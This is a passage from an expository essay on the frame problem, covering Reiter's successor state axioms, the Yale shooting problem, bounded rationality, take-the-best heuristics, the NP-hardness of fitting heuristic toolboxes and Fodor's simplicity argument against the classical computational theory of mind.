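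Grue is also a problem for persistence. Suppose a robot assumes that an object keeps its properties unless something acts on it. If the robot describes an emerald as green, it predicts that the emerald will still be green after t, but if it describes the emerald as grue, it predicts that the emerald will still be grue, and hence blue. The same rule gives conflicting predictions in the two vocabularies, and it does not specify which vocabulary to use.

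James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, since both concern which inferences about the future we can justify. Hayes disagreed, and Dennett's robot shows why the two problems are not identical. It has a perfect table of probabilities, so it has no induction left to do, but it still can't find the bomb. Fetzer's claim fits Fodor's challenge better, since whether we are entitled to assume that colours persist depends on what we have learned about colours, which we can't work out from logic alone.

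In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert (1990) would have liked a proof that, in the right vocabulary, each action changes only a few properties, and perhaps also a procedure by which a robot could discover that vocabulary from experience. He remarked that Fodor seemed to demand all this and more, while most AI researchers took a more practical view. Most of us keep the words that have worked before, which is sensible, but their success so far doesn't show that they describe everything that will matter.

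### How logicians solved the narrow problem

The first main approach was to state persistence as a default. The programmer writes one rule, that a property persists unless there is reason to think otherwise, instead of a separate axiom for each thing an action leaves unchanged. This requires a nonmonotonic logic, such as McCarthy's circumscription, in which new information can undo a conclusion. When circumscription is applied to actions, the reasoner assumes as few exceptions to persistence as the known facts allow.

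Steve Hanks and McDermott himself soon found a case in which this goes wrong, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred, and a shot from a loaded gun kills. We expect Fred to die. But as Lormand explains, the reasoner has two defaults to apply, that living creatures stay alive and that loaded guns stay loaded, and it can't keep both. There are two ways to give one of them up:

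| | The expected story | The other story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive |
| After waiting | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After firing | Fred dead | Fred alive |

In the other story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait. Each story contains exactly one exception to persistence after the loading, so a rule that only minimises exceptions does not favour either one.

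Yoav Shoham proposed keeping the default about the gun because the wait comes before the shot. In effect, he assumed that changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred but an odd one in other cases. If you park your car in the morning and find it gone in the evening, you would have to conclude that it was stolen just before you returned. Leora Morgenstern and others instead kept the default because the shooting gives us some reason to think that Fred has died, while nothing in the story gives us reason to think that the gun has been unloaded. That seems closer to how people think about the case, because it appeals to what could have caused each change.

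A second approach builds causes in from the start and needs only ordinary deductive logic. Schubert, extending an idea of Andrew Haas, proposed what he called explanation closure axioms, which list every action that can bring about a given kind of change. For example, if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down or dropped it. If the robot walks across the room while holding a box, it is still holding the box afterwards, because walking is neither putting down nor dropping. The programmer needs no axiom about whether walking affects holding.

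In 1991 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter turned this idea into what became a standard solution. His method, as lecture slides from York University describe it, is to collect all the effect axioms for one property and rewrite them as a single *successor state axiom*. Write do(a, s) for the situation that results when someone performs action a in situation s. The general pattern is this:

- A property is true in do(a, s) if and only if either a makes it true, or it was already true in s and a does not make it false.

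For the cupboard and for colour, it gives two axioms, in which ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬∃d means "there is no d such that":

- InCupboard(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = PutIn(x) ∨ [InCupboard(x, s) ∧ a ≠ TakeOut(x)]
- Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d))]

Suppose the cup is white and in the cupboard, along with a tea-pot, and the robot performs TakeOut(Cup). The robot can now deduce three things:

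1. The cup is no longer in the cupboard, because the action was TakeOut(Cup) and not PutIn(Cup).
2. The cup is still white, because it was white before and the action was not one of painting.
3. The tea-pot is still in the cupboard, because it was there before and the action was not TakeOut(Tea-pot).

These deductions also rely on a general rule that actions with different names are different actions. Without this rule, TakeOut(Cup) could be the same action as painting the cup.

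With 20 actions and 50 properties, the programmer now writes 50 of these axioms, one for each property, instead of 960 frame axioms and 40 effect axioms. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 properties, there are 10,000 axioms instead of about ten million. Each axiom is longer than a frame axiom, but it lists only the actions that affect its property, which are usually few.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that this solves the representational side of the problem but not the inferential side. The robot can state briefly that most things don't change, but it may still need many steps to prove that a particular thing hasn't changed. To work out the colour of the cup after ten actions, it may have to apply the colour axiom ten times.

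Schubert had already found a shortcut for some cases. He proved that, for a property such as whether a robot in a simple world is holding an object, the program can just look up the most recent record. If the programmer has correctly listed every action that can begin or end the holding, the lookup always gives the same answer as a full deduction, and on average it takes the same short time however long the plan is. McDermott's strategy of letting sleeping dogs lie can therefore be valid reasoning when such a list is available.

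### What the solution takes for granted

The axiom about the cupboard has a serious flaw, because it can give the robot a valid proof of a false statement. Suppose again that a spoon is resting in the cup when the robot takes the cup out. The spoon was in the cupboard before, and the action was not TakeOut(Spoon), so the robot can prove that the spoon is still in the cupboard. STRIPS would merely have failed to update an old record.

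A better axiom takes account of containers. Let With(x, y, s) mean that in situation s, x either is y itself or is resting in y. Then:

- InCupboard(x, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃y [a = PutIn(y) ∧ With(x, y, s)] ∨ [InCupboard(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y (a = TakeOut(y) ∧ With(x, y, s))]

Here ∃y means "there is some y such that". The spoon is now among the things that leave with the cup. Schubert worked out a similar case in detail. A robot picks up a blue box with a cup inside it and walks to another part of the room. He could deduce from his axioms that the cup ends up there too, that the box is still blue, and that the doormat has not moved.

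But suppose jam has stuck a saucer to the bottom of the cup. The saucer is not resting in the cup, so the robot can prove that the saucer is still in the cupboard. The programmer can add a clause about sticking and then, perhaps, another about a cloth caught on the handle.

The trouble comes from the words "if and only if". An effect axiom such as "taking a thing out removes it from the cupboard" needs only the "if". To deduce that something has not changed, the robot also needs the "only if", which means that nothing else can change it. In teaching slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) begin describing what would count as a solution by supposing that someone has written down all the effect axioms. Lormand considers such assumptions "hugely and implausibly bold". Reiter was more cautious, and qualified the simple solution in his title with "(sometimes)".

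The solution therefore rests on two lists the programmer has to supply. The first is the vocabulary of properties and actions the robot can reason about. The second gives the ways each property can change. Together they bound what is relevant, because the robot treats anything outside them as having no effect. Fodor said nobody could draw up this kind of bound in advance.

Schubert acknowledged that his lists were meant only for "causally insulated, predictable worlds, free of booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes". One of his axioms says that an object changes location only if the robot walks and the object is either the robot itself or something it is carrying. It follows that if the robot merely picks up a box, nothing anywhere changes location in the meantime. This is reasonable for a closed room with one robot, but absurd for the world at large.

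Listing more causes does not save such axioms, as Schubert's example of the money in his pocket shows. At first the axiom falsely lists spending as the only way to lose money. Schubert spends nothing while he waits for a bus, so he can prove that he still has his fare. Adding loss and theft makes the list more accurate, but he can no longer prove that he has the fare, because waiting for a bus doesn't rule out a pickpocket.

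### Is this a fault in the logic?

There is a good case that a logic of action doesn't have to settle what is relevant. Logic determines what follows from a set of premises, but whether a list of the causes at work in a kitchen is complete depends on facts about the kitchen. Similarly, a shopkeeper can add up a pile of invoices correctly without discovering that one is missing. McCarthy and Hayes had asked how to state concisely what actions leave unchanged, and Reiter's axioms do so, at least where each action has a definite outcome. On this point, the AI researchers were right to complain about how philosophers used the name "frame problem".

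The assumption also predates Reiter. Each of the 960 frame axioms in the earlier example was a claim that some action is irrelevant to some property, and each could be false. For example, moving an object does change its colour if the robot moves it into a pot of paint. Reiter's method gathers these claims into 50 axioms, which are much easier to inspect. A designer can read the axiom for colour and ask whether painting is the only thing that changes it, and someone else can point out that sunlight and tea stains do too.

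The logic is more open to criticism as a theory of how people think. Dennett called a design a "cognitive wheel" if it works well as technology but is profoundly unlike anything in biology, just as no large animal runs on wheels. He suspected that every existing proposal for dealing with the frame problem, including circumscription, was a cognitive wheel. He allowed that McCarthy could make the more modest claim of clarifying what any reasoner, biological or not, has to achieve. But successor state axioms do not explain how a person notices that the saucer is stuck to the cup when this was not on any list she had written.

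Someone who wants a guarantee needs to know where the lists came from. In chess, the rules list every way a piece can leave its square, so a programmer can copy them and be sure nothing is missing. Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, worked in rooms so bare that its designers could consider every property it had to deal with. In both cases the list was complete because people had made the world fit it. No rules list everything that can happen in a kitchen, or in the world where an AI system would have to be safe.

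Schubert thought that probabilities were the best approach. We know that a penny on the pavement is more likely to be there tomorrow than a dollar bill, and that phones seldom move overnight. He preferred using this knowledge to default persistence, in which we infer that a phone stays put simply because we have no information to the contrary. Frequencies can also be used without a complete list of causes, because a record of how often phones move includes moves from causes that nobody thought to list. But we have to assume that tonight is like the nights in the record, and we can record only the properties we have words for.

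The logic can sometimes expose an omission afterwards. If the robot has proved that the saucer is in the cupboard and then sees it hanging from the cup, its axioms contradict its observation, and the designer knows that something is missing. McCarthy observed in 1985 that most existing programs worked because people had debugged the facts they contained, and that such a program could start drawing false conclusions when someone added another true fact. Debugging can make a robot very reliable, but the designer learns about the jam only after the saucer has moved.

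## The reply from bounded rationality and heuristics

People also overlook things like the jam, and most of the time they still get their tea. Several replies to Fodor start from this fact. In these replies, the test of a reasoner is how well it does with the time, information and computing power it has, whether or not it has considered everything that might matter. This view, called bounded rationality, is older than the frame problem.

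### Satisficing and small worlds

The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice instead of maximizing. As Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain in *Homo Heuristicus*, someone who satisfices while house-hunting sets an aspiration level and takes the first house that meets it. She doesn't need to know what else will come onto the market. Simon attributed satisficing to the difficulty of the problems as well as to human weakness. Every position in chess has a best move, but neither people nor computers can calculate it in a reasonable time, so they settle for a good one.

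Satisficing limits the search through houses, but it doesn't determine what makes a house good enough. If the buyer's aspiration level covers price, size and distance from work, she will take a house that meets all three criteria even if the council is about to build a motorway behind it. Simon's successors saw part of this difficulty. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, concede that just setting the aspiration level can take a lot of deliberation.

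The American statistician L. J. Savage reached a similar limit while defending maximization. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if she assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each consequence, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son quotes him as summing up this outlook with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing one with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Someone who took the first proverb to its extreme would consider every way the world might be, then make a single decision about how to live her whole life. Savage thought people could not plan even a picnic this way. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that he called it "preposterous"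 and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

A small world is a simplified decision problem that leaves out distinctions in the full situation, which Savage called the grand world. In his example, a man named Jones chooses between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. In the small world, each choice has a certain outcome. In the grand world, how much Jones enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he may regret buying any car if someone in his family falls ill.

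Some problems are already small enough that all the relevant conditions are known. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives the example of a manufacturer who uses solid geometry to find the can that holds 12 ounces of soup with the least tin, and can safely claim that no other design uses less. An aircraft maker cannot safely claim that its flight control system is the best possible, because it does not know all the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

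Under Savage's test, a small world is satisfactory if a person's choices within it are consistent enough to yield probabilities, and these equal the probabilities she would give to the same events in the grand world. A small world can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose Anna thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow, and someone offers her bets whose prize is a ticket to an open-air concert that day. The ticket is worth 10 to her if it is sunny and 2 if it rains, but in the small world the outcome is just that she wins a ticket, whatever the weather.

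- A bet on sunshine is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her.
- A bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to her.

An analyst who gives the ticket one fixed value will conclude that Anna thinks sunshine is five times as likely as rain, and so gives rain a probability of 1/6, when she actually gives it 1/2. If every other prize on offer also loses four-fifths of its value in the rain, all her choices will be consistent with 1/6.

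Nobody working inside the small world can therefore apply the second half of the test. It requires a comparison with the grand world, and people use small worlds because they can't describe the grand one. Savage thought it unlikely that such a mismatch would often mislead us, but he admitted that he could not find a usable criterion for ruling it out. He left the choice of small worlds to judgement and experience, much as Duhem had left the choice of which belief to revise to good sense.

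### Is more thinking worth the time?

If a robot can't consider everything, it could at least work out whether considering one more thing would pay. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), and it offers a direct answer to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. They treated each piece of thinking as an action with a cost and a benefit. The cost is mainly the time it takes, and the benefit is that the robot may change its mind and do something better. In simplified notation, the value of a computation c is:

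VOC(c) = E[U_c(a_c) − U_c(a₀)] − cost(c)

Here a₀ is the action that looks best now, a_c is the action that will look best after the computation, and U_c is the robot's estimate of an action's value after the computation. The robot doesn't yet know what the computation will show, so E averages over the possible results. If any computation has a positive value, the robot carries out the one with the highest value. Otherwise, it stops thinking and acts.

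Dennett's robot and its battery can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. The robot can pull out the wagon, which it values at 60, or carry the battery out by hand, which it values at 50. It is considering whether to check what else is on the wagon first. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that it will find something dangerous, which would make pulling the wagon worth 0, and an 80 per cent chance that it won't, which would make pulling the wagon worth 75. These average to the present value of 60. The check would take time worth 3.

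- If the robot finds something dangerous, it carries the battery by hand and gains 50 − 0 = 50.
- If it finds nothing, it pulls the wagon as planned and gains 0.

The expected gain is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the value of checking is 10 − 3 = 7, and the robot should check. We also subtract 3 for working out whether the walls will keep their colour, but no answer would change the robot's plan, so the value of working it out is −3. The robot therefore skips that question and avoids the mistake that destroyed R1D1.

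However, the answer depends on the 20 per cent estimate. If the robot had estimated only a 2 per cent chance of finding something dangerous, the expected gain would have been 1 and the value of checking would have been −2. It would have pulled out the wagon, and the bomb with it, and this would have been rational by its own estimates. The robot needs a view of what might matter before it can estimate the value of further thought, and it can't assign a value of computation to a possibility it has never represented.

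Russell and Wefald applied the method to game-playing programs, which could estimate the value of searching further from statistics on how much earlier searches had changed their evaluations. These statistics are a reasonable basis for the estimates, and games suit the method because the rules list every legal move. Todd and Gigerenzer doubt the approach outside such settings, objecting that a mind that calculates whether each further search is worthwhile can need even more knowledge and computation than one that considers everything. R2D1 had the same trouble when it sat outside the room judging the relevance of thousands of implications. The objection is weaker if the robot can make the estimates from past experience with little computation, but then it is relying on that experience applying to the present case.

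Looking only one step ahead, which Russell and Wefald recognised as a simplification, creates a further difficulty. The layer of algae and the laboratory's finding were evidence about the dim Sun only when combined, so an astronomer who valued each inquiry separately would see no benefit in either.

Psychologists have taken up the general idea to explain human behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths (2019) describe recent work in several fields that adds cognitive constraints to models of rational choice. A researcher can use such a model to show that a person's shortcut was sensible given the time and effort that thinking takes, but the researcher still decides which possibilities the model contains.

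### Effects against effort

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson replied differently in *Relevance* (1986), objecting to Fodor's choice of science as the model for thinking. Understanding what somebody says is also an inference that can draw on anything we know, yet we do it almost instantly, so they thought it a better case to study.

In their theory, new information is relevant to a person to the extent that it has large effects on what she believes, and to the extent that processing it takes little effort. It can have an effect by strengthening a belief, by contradicting one, or by combining with what she already believes to yield a conclusion that follows from neither alone. One of their examples is a guest, also called Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She rings her host to ask what is for dinner, and he could truthfully give any of these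 answers:

- We are serving meat.
- We are serving chicken.
- Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46.

The second answer is more relevant to her than the first because more follows from it, including that the meal would make her ill. It is also more relevant than the third. Since 7² − 3 is 46, she can learn the same thing from both, but the third requires some arithmetic.

Sperber and Wilson held that human minds tend to seek the greatest effect for the least effort. A hearer tries interpretations in the order in which they come to mind and stops when she reaches one that is as relevant as she had reason to expect. She starts with the background beliefs that are easiest to recall and goes further only if these yield too little, rather than fixing a set of beliefs first and then searching it. She doesn't have to calculate effects and effort as numbers, just as a runner doesn't have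 to calculate how tired she is.

This works well in conversation, partly because speakers help. The host knows why Mary is asking and chooses an answer from which she can easily draw the right conclusion. McCarthy's river puzzle depended on a similar understanding between setter and solver. An astronomer gets no such help in seeing the relevance of the algae in the lake bed, because nobody put them there to communicate anything.

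Sperber and Wilson also mean something different by relevance from what Fodor needed. In their sense, a fact is less relevant the harder it is to reach. The fact about the alga could have overturned the astronomer's conclusion, but it would have been barely relevant to her in this sense, because she would have had to learn some botany to use it. A mind that seeks effects with little effort will tend to find facts that are important and easy to reach. Nothing guarantees that the important facts are easy to reach, and Sperber and Wilson did not claim otherwise.

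### One good reason

The third reply goes further and denies that considering more would always be better. From the 1990s, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied what they called fast and frugal heuristics. A heuristic in this sense is a rule of inference or choice that deliberately ignores part of the available information. Todd and Gigerenzer give the example of a doctor who must decide quickly whether a heart-attack patient is at high risk. Hospitals take many measurements from such patients, but a decision tree that the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed needs at most three questions:

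1. Did the patient's systolic blood pressure stay above 91 over the first 24 hours? If not, the patient is at high risk.
2. If so, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the risk is low.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat? If so, the risk is high, and otherwise it is low.

The tree classifies patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that use all the measurements.

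The heuristic that the group tested most is take-the-best. It applies when somebody has to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person goes through a list of cues, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Gigerenzer and Brighton set out three rules:

- **Search:** look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
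- **Stopping:** stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
- **Decision:** choose the city that this cue favours.

The validity of a cue is the proportion of its inferences that are correct. If the football cue separates 100 pairs of cities, and the city with the team is larger in 87 of them, its validity is 0.87.

Suppose city A has a football team but no university, intercity railway station or state parliament, while city B has those three but no football team. If football has the highest validity of the four cues, take-the-best chooses A at once, because it decides by the first cue that separates the cities, however many less valid cues favour the other city. Tallying, which counts the cues on each side, would choose B by three to one.

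In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the heuristic in 20 environments, meaning sets of real data. Collins, in *Model complexity*, mentions school dropout rates and the fertility of fish among the things to predict. The main rival was multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue. Another rival, Minimalist, works like take-the-best but looks up the cues in random order. The researchers let each method learn from one half of the data and tested it on the other half. The average results were as follows:

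| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on data already seen | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the original data best, but take-the-best predicted new data most accurately while using less than a third of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. In later work on the German cities, Brighton found that take-the-best also predicted better than several more complex learning methods.

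### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with a standard formula from statistics:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Imagine that a method learns from many different samples of the same data. Bias is the difference between its average answer and the truth, and variance measures how much its answers change from one sample to another. Suppose the true value is 50. A method that always gives the answer 48 has a bias of −2 and a variance of 0, so its mean squared error, leaving noise aside, is 4. Another method gives 44 for half the samples and 56 for the rest. It has no bias, but its variance and mean squared error are both 36, so the biased method is the better one to use.

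A more flexible method can follow the real pattern in the data more closely, but it also fits random variation in the sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days.

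Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. University towns may also tend to have intercity stations, for example, so the second fact adds less once we know the first. A method that tries to account for this has to estimate many such connections, and from a small sample it will get some of them badly wrong. When the researchers changed take-the-best to account for them, its predictions became no better than those of more elaborate methods. But in a different, artificial environment, the changed version predicted better than the original. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that any heuristic can fail if the environment doesn't suit it.

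This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a rational person should always use all the evidence she has. It is a weaker reply to Fodor, because a cue that we can successfully ignore may still be relevant. Whether a city has a university is evidence about its size even if take-the-best stops before checking that cue. With a small sample, we can lose more accuracy by misjudging the weight of such evidence than we gain by using it, but a larger sample can reverse this.

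Take-the-best also depends on knowing which cues matter most. Minimalist has the same stopping and decision rules, but it was right on only 65 per cent of the new cases, compared with 71 per cent for take-the-best. The six-point difference comes from looking up the cues in order of validity, and somebody first has to learn that order from cases in which the answer is known.

A more basic limit is that every method in the contest chose from cues that people had already selected. On average, take-the-best used 2.4 of the 7.7 available cues, but whoever compiled the data had already reduced everything known about German cities or fish to those few cues. By Savage's standard, the contest that the heuristics won took place in 20 small worlds.

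Some heuristics can do without such a list. A fielder who wants to catch a high ball can watch it and run so that the angle of her gaze stays constant, which will bring her to where the ball comes down. She doesn't have to consider the wind, the spin or the air resistance, because their effects on the ball's flight also change the angle she is watching. A single well-chosen variable can thus stand in for many facts that the fielder never represents, though not for facts that don't affect the ball, such as a fence in her path.

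### Who chooses the heuristic?

Fodor replied in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that heuristics move the relevance problem to the choice of when to apply them. "Back the player you have heard of" helps predict tennis matches but not coin tosses. To apply it correctly, we have to judge that fame is relevant to tennis and irrelevant to coins. We would need another rule to make that judgement, and a further rule to choose that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the objection without the regress. We can excuse a reasoner for considering only some of what it knows, since people do the same, but this leaves open how to decide which part to consider.

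The regress is the weaker part of Fodor's argument, because a mind need not choose its heuristics by deliberating. A few features of the situation may trigger one, as the sight of a ball in the air may trigger the fielder's. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) describes such a mind, in which a selector checks for certain cues in a fixed order and applies the heuristic attached to the first one it finds. The selector is also a simple heuristic, and nothing has to select it. Such a mind can also remain unencapsulated, since any fact could in principle serve as a cue. It is therefore an alternative to a mind made entirely of modules, which Carruthers thinks tractable computation requires.

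But stopping the regress doesn't explain why the triggers are the right ones. The philosopher Sheldon Chow made this point in a 2013 assessment of the heuristic reply, where he distinguished considering a manageable amount of information from considering the right information. Any cut-off keeps the amount manageable. For example, we could consult only the top three items on our shopping list whatever the question, but they would seldom help us answer it. Chow also argued that successful computer programs that use heuristics don't solve the problem, because their programmers had already worked out what was relevant to the task.

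Chow did think that heuristics explain a good deal when they work on well-organised knowledge. Someone looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a large bookcase will find it quickly if the books are arranged by author, but no search method will help much if they are in no order. He suggested that human memory is organised so that useful facts are usually easy to retrieve, but he largely left open how it comes to be organised that way.

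Chow also rejected an assumption behind Fodor's argument, that people somehow take everything relevant into account. In his view we don't, and in daily life we don't even try, so psychologists have no such success to explain. This seems right, and it removes much of the mystery from ordinary thinking. Chow made an exception for high-stakes work such as science, where people may need more than a passable answer and do try to make sure they have missed nothing, though he thought that for most interesting questions they could not manage this in practice.

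### Can evolution and learning do the fitting?

Defenders of heuristics say the triggers are right because natural selection, culture and individual learning have, over a long time, fitted our heuristics to our environments. They call this collection of heuristics the adaptive toolbox. Norway rats, for instance, prefer foods that they have smelled on the breath of other rats, which is a good rule because those rats have eaten the food and survived.

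In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) questioned whether any such process could find the right heuristics in a reasonable time. Gigerenzer's group had criticised classical theories of rationality for requiring impossibly long computations, as if people had the powers of a demon. Otworowska and colleagues argued that the group's own toolbox theory implicitly makes the same demand, because it assumes that adaptation will find the right heuristics.

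Rich and colleagues present their group's formal version of the problem, which begins with a list of events, a list of situations in which some of the events occur, and a list of possible actions. For each situation, it specifies which actions would be satisfactory. A toolbox consists of a selector and a set of heuristics, and its score is the proportion of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size whose score reaches a given minimum.

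With only 10 actions and 40 events, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. A large number of candidates does not by itself make a search hard, since we can find a name in a sorted directory without reading most of it. So the researchers proved that the task is NP-hard. A quick general method for fitting toolboxes would therefore also give a quick method for thousands of other problems. Nobody has ever found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. With all known general methods, the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the number of steps doubles with each added event, 60 events require about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take some 36 million years at 1,000 steps a second.

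Rich and colleagues then tried to make the task easier, but it is still NP-hard even if we know beforehand that a good enough toolbox exists. It is also NP-hard if the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time and we start with a toolbox that suited the old environment, because a small change can require a complete rearrangement of the toolbox. Setting the minimum score low or allowing only a single heuristic does not help either.

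A defender can answer that evolution has evidently managed it, since people and animals use heuristics very successfully. Rich and colleagues reply that the known successes cover a small part of what people do, and that researchers picked both the tasks and the environments. They compare an appeal to luck with explaining 100 tails in a row by chance. A fair coin could do this, but we would look for another explanation. And since environments keep changing, our ancestors would have needed such luck repeatedly.

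The defenders' better answer is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The theorem rules out a quick method that works for every describable environment, but evolution only had to fit heuristics to environments on Earth, and a problem that is hard in general can be easy in most of the cases that arise. Rich and colleagues accept this. They regard the toolbox theory as incomplete rather than false, and they ask its defenders to identify the features of real environments that make the fitting feasible. The proof therefore leaves open the possibility that evolution and learning fitted our heuristics, but it does show that citing evolution does not yet explain how the fitting was feasible.

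Finding a toolbox is the hard part of this problem. Anyone who has the complete list of situations can easily check a finished toolbox by running it through them and counting the satisfactory actions. The problem as stated supplies that list, but a designer who wants to certify a relevance bound for the real world doesn't have it.

### What a good record supports

Together, these replies explain a lot about how people do well without considering everything. We learn from experience which cues to look up first and roughly when further thought is worthwhile. The most useful facts are often the easiest to recall, and trying to use the rest can make us less accurate. We can do all this without knowing that the facts we leave out are irrelevant. The success of heuristics shows that isotropy does not prevent a mind with limited time from reasoning well.

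The tests on new data come closest to providing a certified bound on what is relevant, because they let us estimate how often a heuristic will be right. When take-the-best chooses correctly in 71 per cent of new cases, we can expect about the same rate in further cases from the same source. Many users need only this success rate, but it does not show that nothing outside the list of cues matters, and the 29 per cent of wrong answers give no reason to think so.

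The estimate also holds only for patients "from the same source". Suppose doctors begin to give many older patients a drug that slows the heart. Some patients in serious danger will then no longer have a fast heartbeat, and the decision tree will classify them as low risk. The tree has no question about drugs, and it didn't need one for the patients on whom Breiman and his colleagues built it. Its success rate was accurate for those patients, but studying more of them could not have revealed the effect of a drug that none of them took.

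## Fodor's argument of 2000 from simplicity, and replies about the design of minds

The doctors' decision tree uses one fact at a time. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that we can't make every judgement this way, because some depend on a feature of a whole set of beliefs. His main example was simplicity. We tend to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, and Fodor thought the standard computational account of the mind could not explain how we do this.

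That account, which Fodor had done much to establish, is the classical computational theory of mind. It holds that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' form. Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, compares this with the methods for multiplication and long division that children learn at school. A pupil follows rules about written digits and gets the right answer without thinking about what numbers are. She would need different rules for Roman numerals.

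### Local form and global simplicity

Form in this sense is local. Fodor, quoted in Wilson's (2004) *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, explains that we can see a sentence's structure without looking outside the sentence, just as we can see how a word is spelled without looking outside the word. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow therefore has the same form whatever else we believe. But that thought greatly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago and makes no difference to a plan to drive there.

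The same belief can simplify one theory and complicate another. Suppose two families come down to breakfast, and in each house someone suggests that a cat got in overnight. We can measure the complexity of each family's theory by counting the separate assumptions it needs.

The first family finds the fish gone, a cup broken and milk on the floor. They had supposed that a guest ate the fish, a draught knocked over the cup and a child spilled the milk, but the cat explains all three. The second family finds the kitchen as they left it, with the doors locked and a fish on the table. To believe in the cat, they must also assume that it got in some unknown way and didn't want the fish.

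| | Assumptions without the cat | Assumptions with the cat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Second family | 0 | 3 | +3 |

The sentence "A cat got in" is the same in both houses, so we can't tell from its words alone whether it will remove two assumptions or add three.

Fodor's argument, shortened from the reconstruction by Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, runs as follows:

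1. What a belief contributes to the simplicity of a theory affects how we think.
2. If the classical theory is true, this contribution must be a feature that the belief keeps in every context, as it keeps its form.
3. A belief with such a feature can only add or subtract the same amount of complexity everywhere.
4. Beliefs don't add or subtract the same amount everywhere.
5. So the classical theory cannot be true of thinking in general.

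Fodor's argument from simplicity sharpens the Quinean half of his 1983 argument, in which support for a belief depends on features of the whole belief system. Isotropy, the other half, concerns where evidence may come from. An archivist looking for a letter that proves someone forged a will may find it in any box, but she can stop once she has it. She can't learn from any single letter whether most of the letters are about shipping. A mind could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Even if it instantly found every relevant fact, it would still have to judge which theory of those facts was simplest.

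### Can a program assess a whole theory?

Ludwig and Schneider reject step 3, arguing that the same contribution can have different results. A gram of matter adds the same mass to the Moon as to a star on the brink of collapse, but it would hardly change the Moon's size and could change the star's enormously.

Fodor himself distinguished what a sentence contributes to a text from the effect of adding it. Adding "John loves Mary" makes the total number of words even if it was odd and odd if it was even, but the sentence contributes three words either way. Fodor denied that simplicity is constant in this way, because a thought doesn't add the same degree of complexity to every theory. But he had defined the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much it complicates any theory we add it to. Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating, because something that determines this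 for every theory can't change from one theory to the next.

This might seem to exploit a careless definition, so they also consider a repaired version of the argument, in which a belief is simple or complex in the same sense as a theory, and the complexity of the whole is the sum of the complexities of its parts. They answer with shapes made of small squares, where a shape with fewer sides is simpler. Three squares in an L have six sides, and filling the corner with a fourth makes a large square with only four. But placing a small square on top of one end of a row of two turns a four-sided shape into a six-sided one. The added square has four sides in both cases, so the complexity of the whole is not a sum.

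A program could handle the two breakfasts just as easily. Given a list of what each family saw and of what each assumption explains, it could count the assumptions with and without the cat and get −2 and +3. Every step would depend only on the form of some sentence on the list. Fodor's argument therefore doesn't show that a classical computer can't assess simplicity. Counting assumptions is a crude measure, but Fodor offered no better measure that a program couldn't apply.

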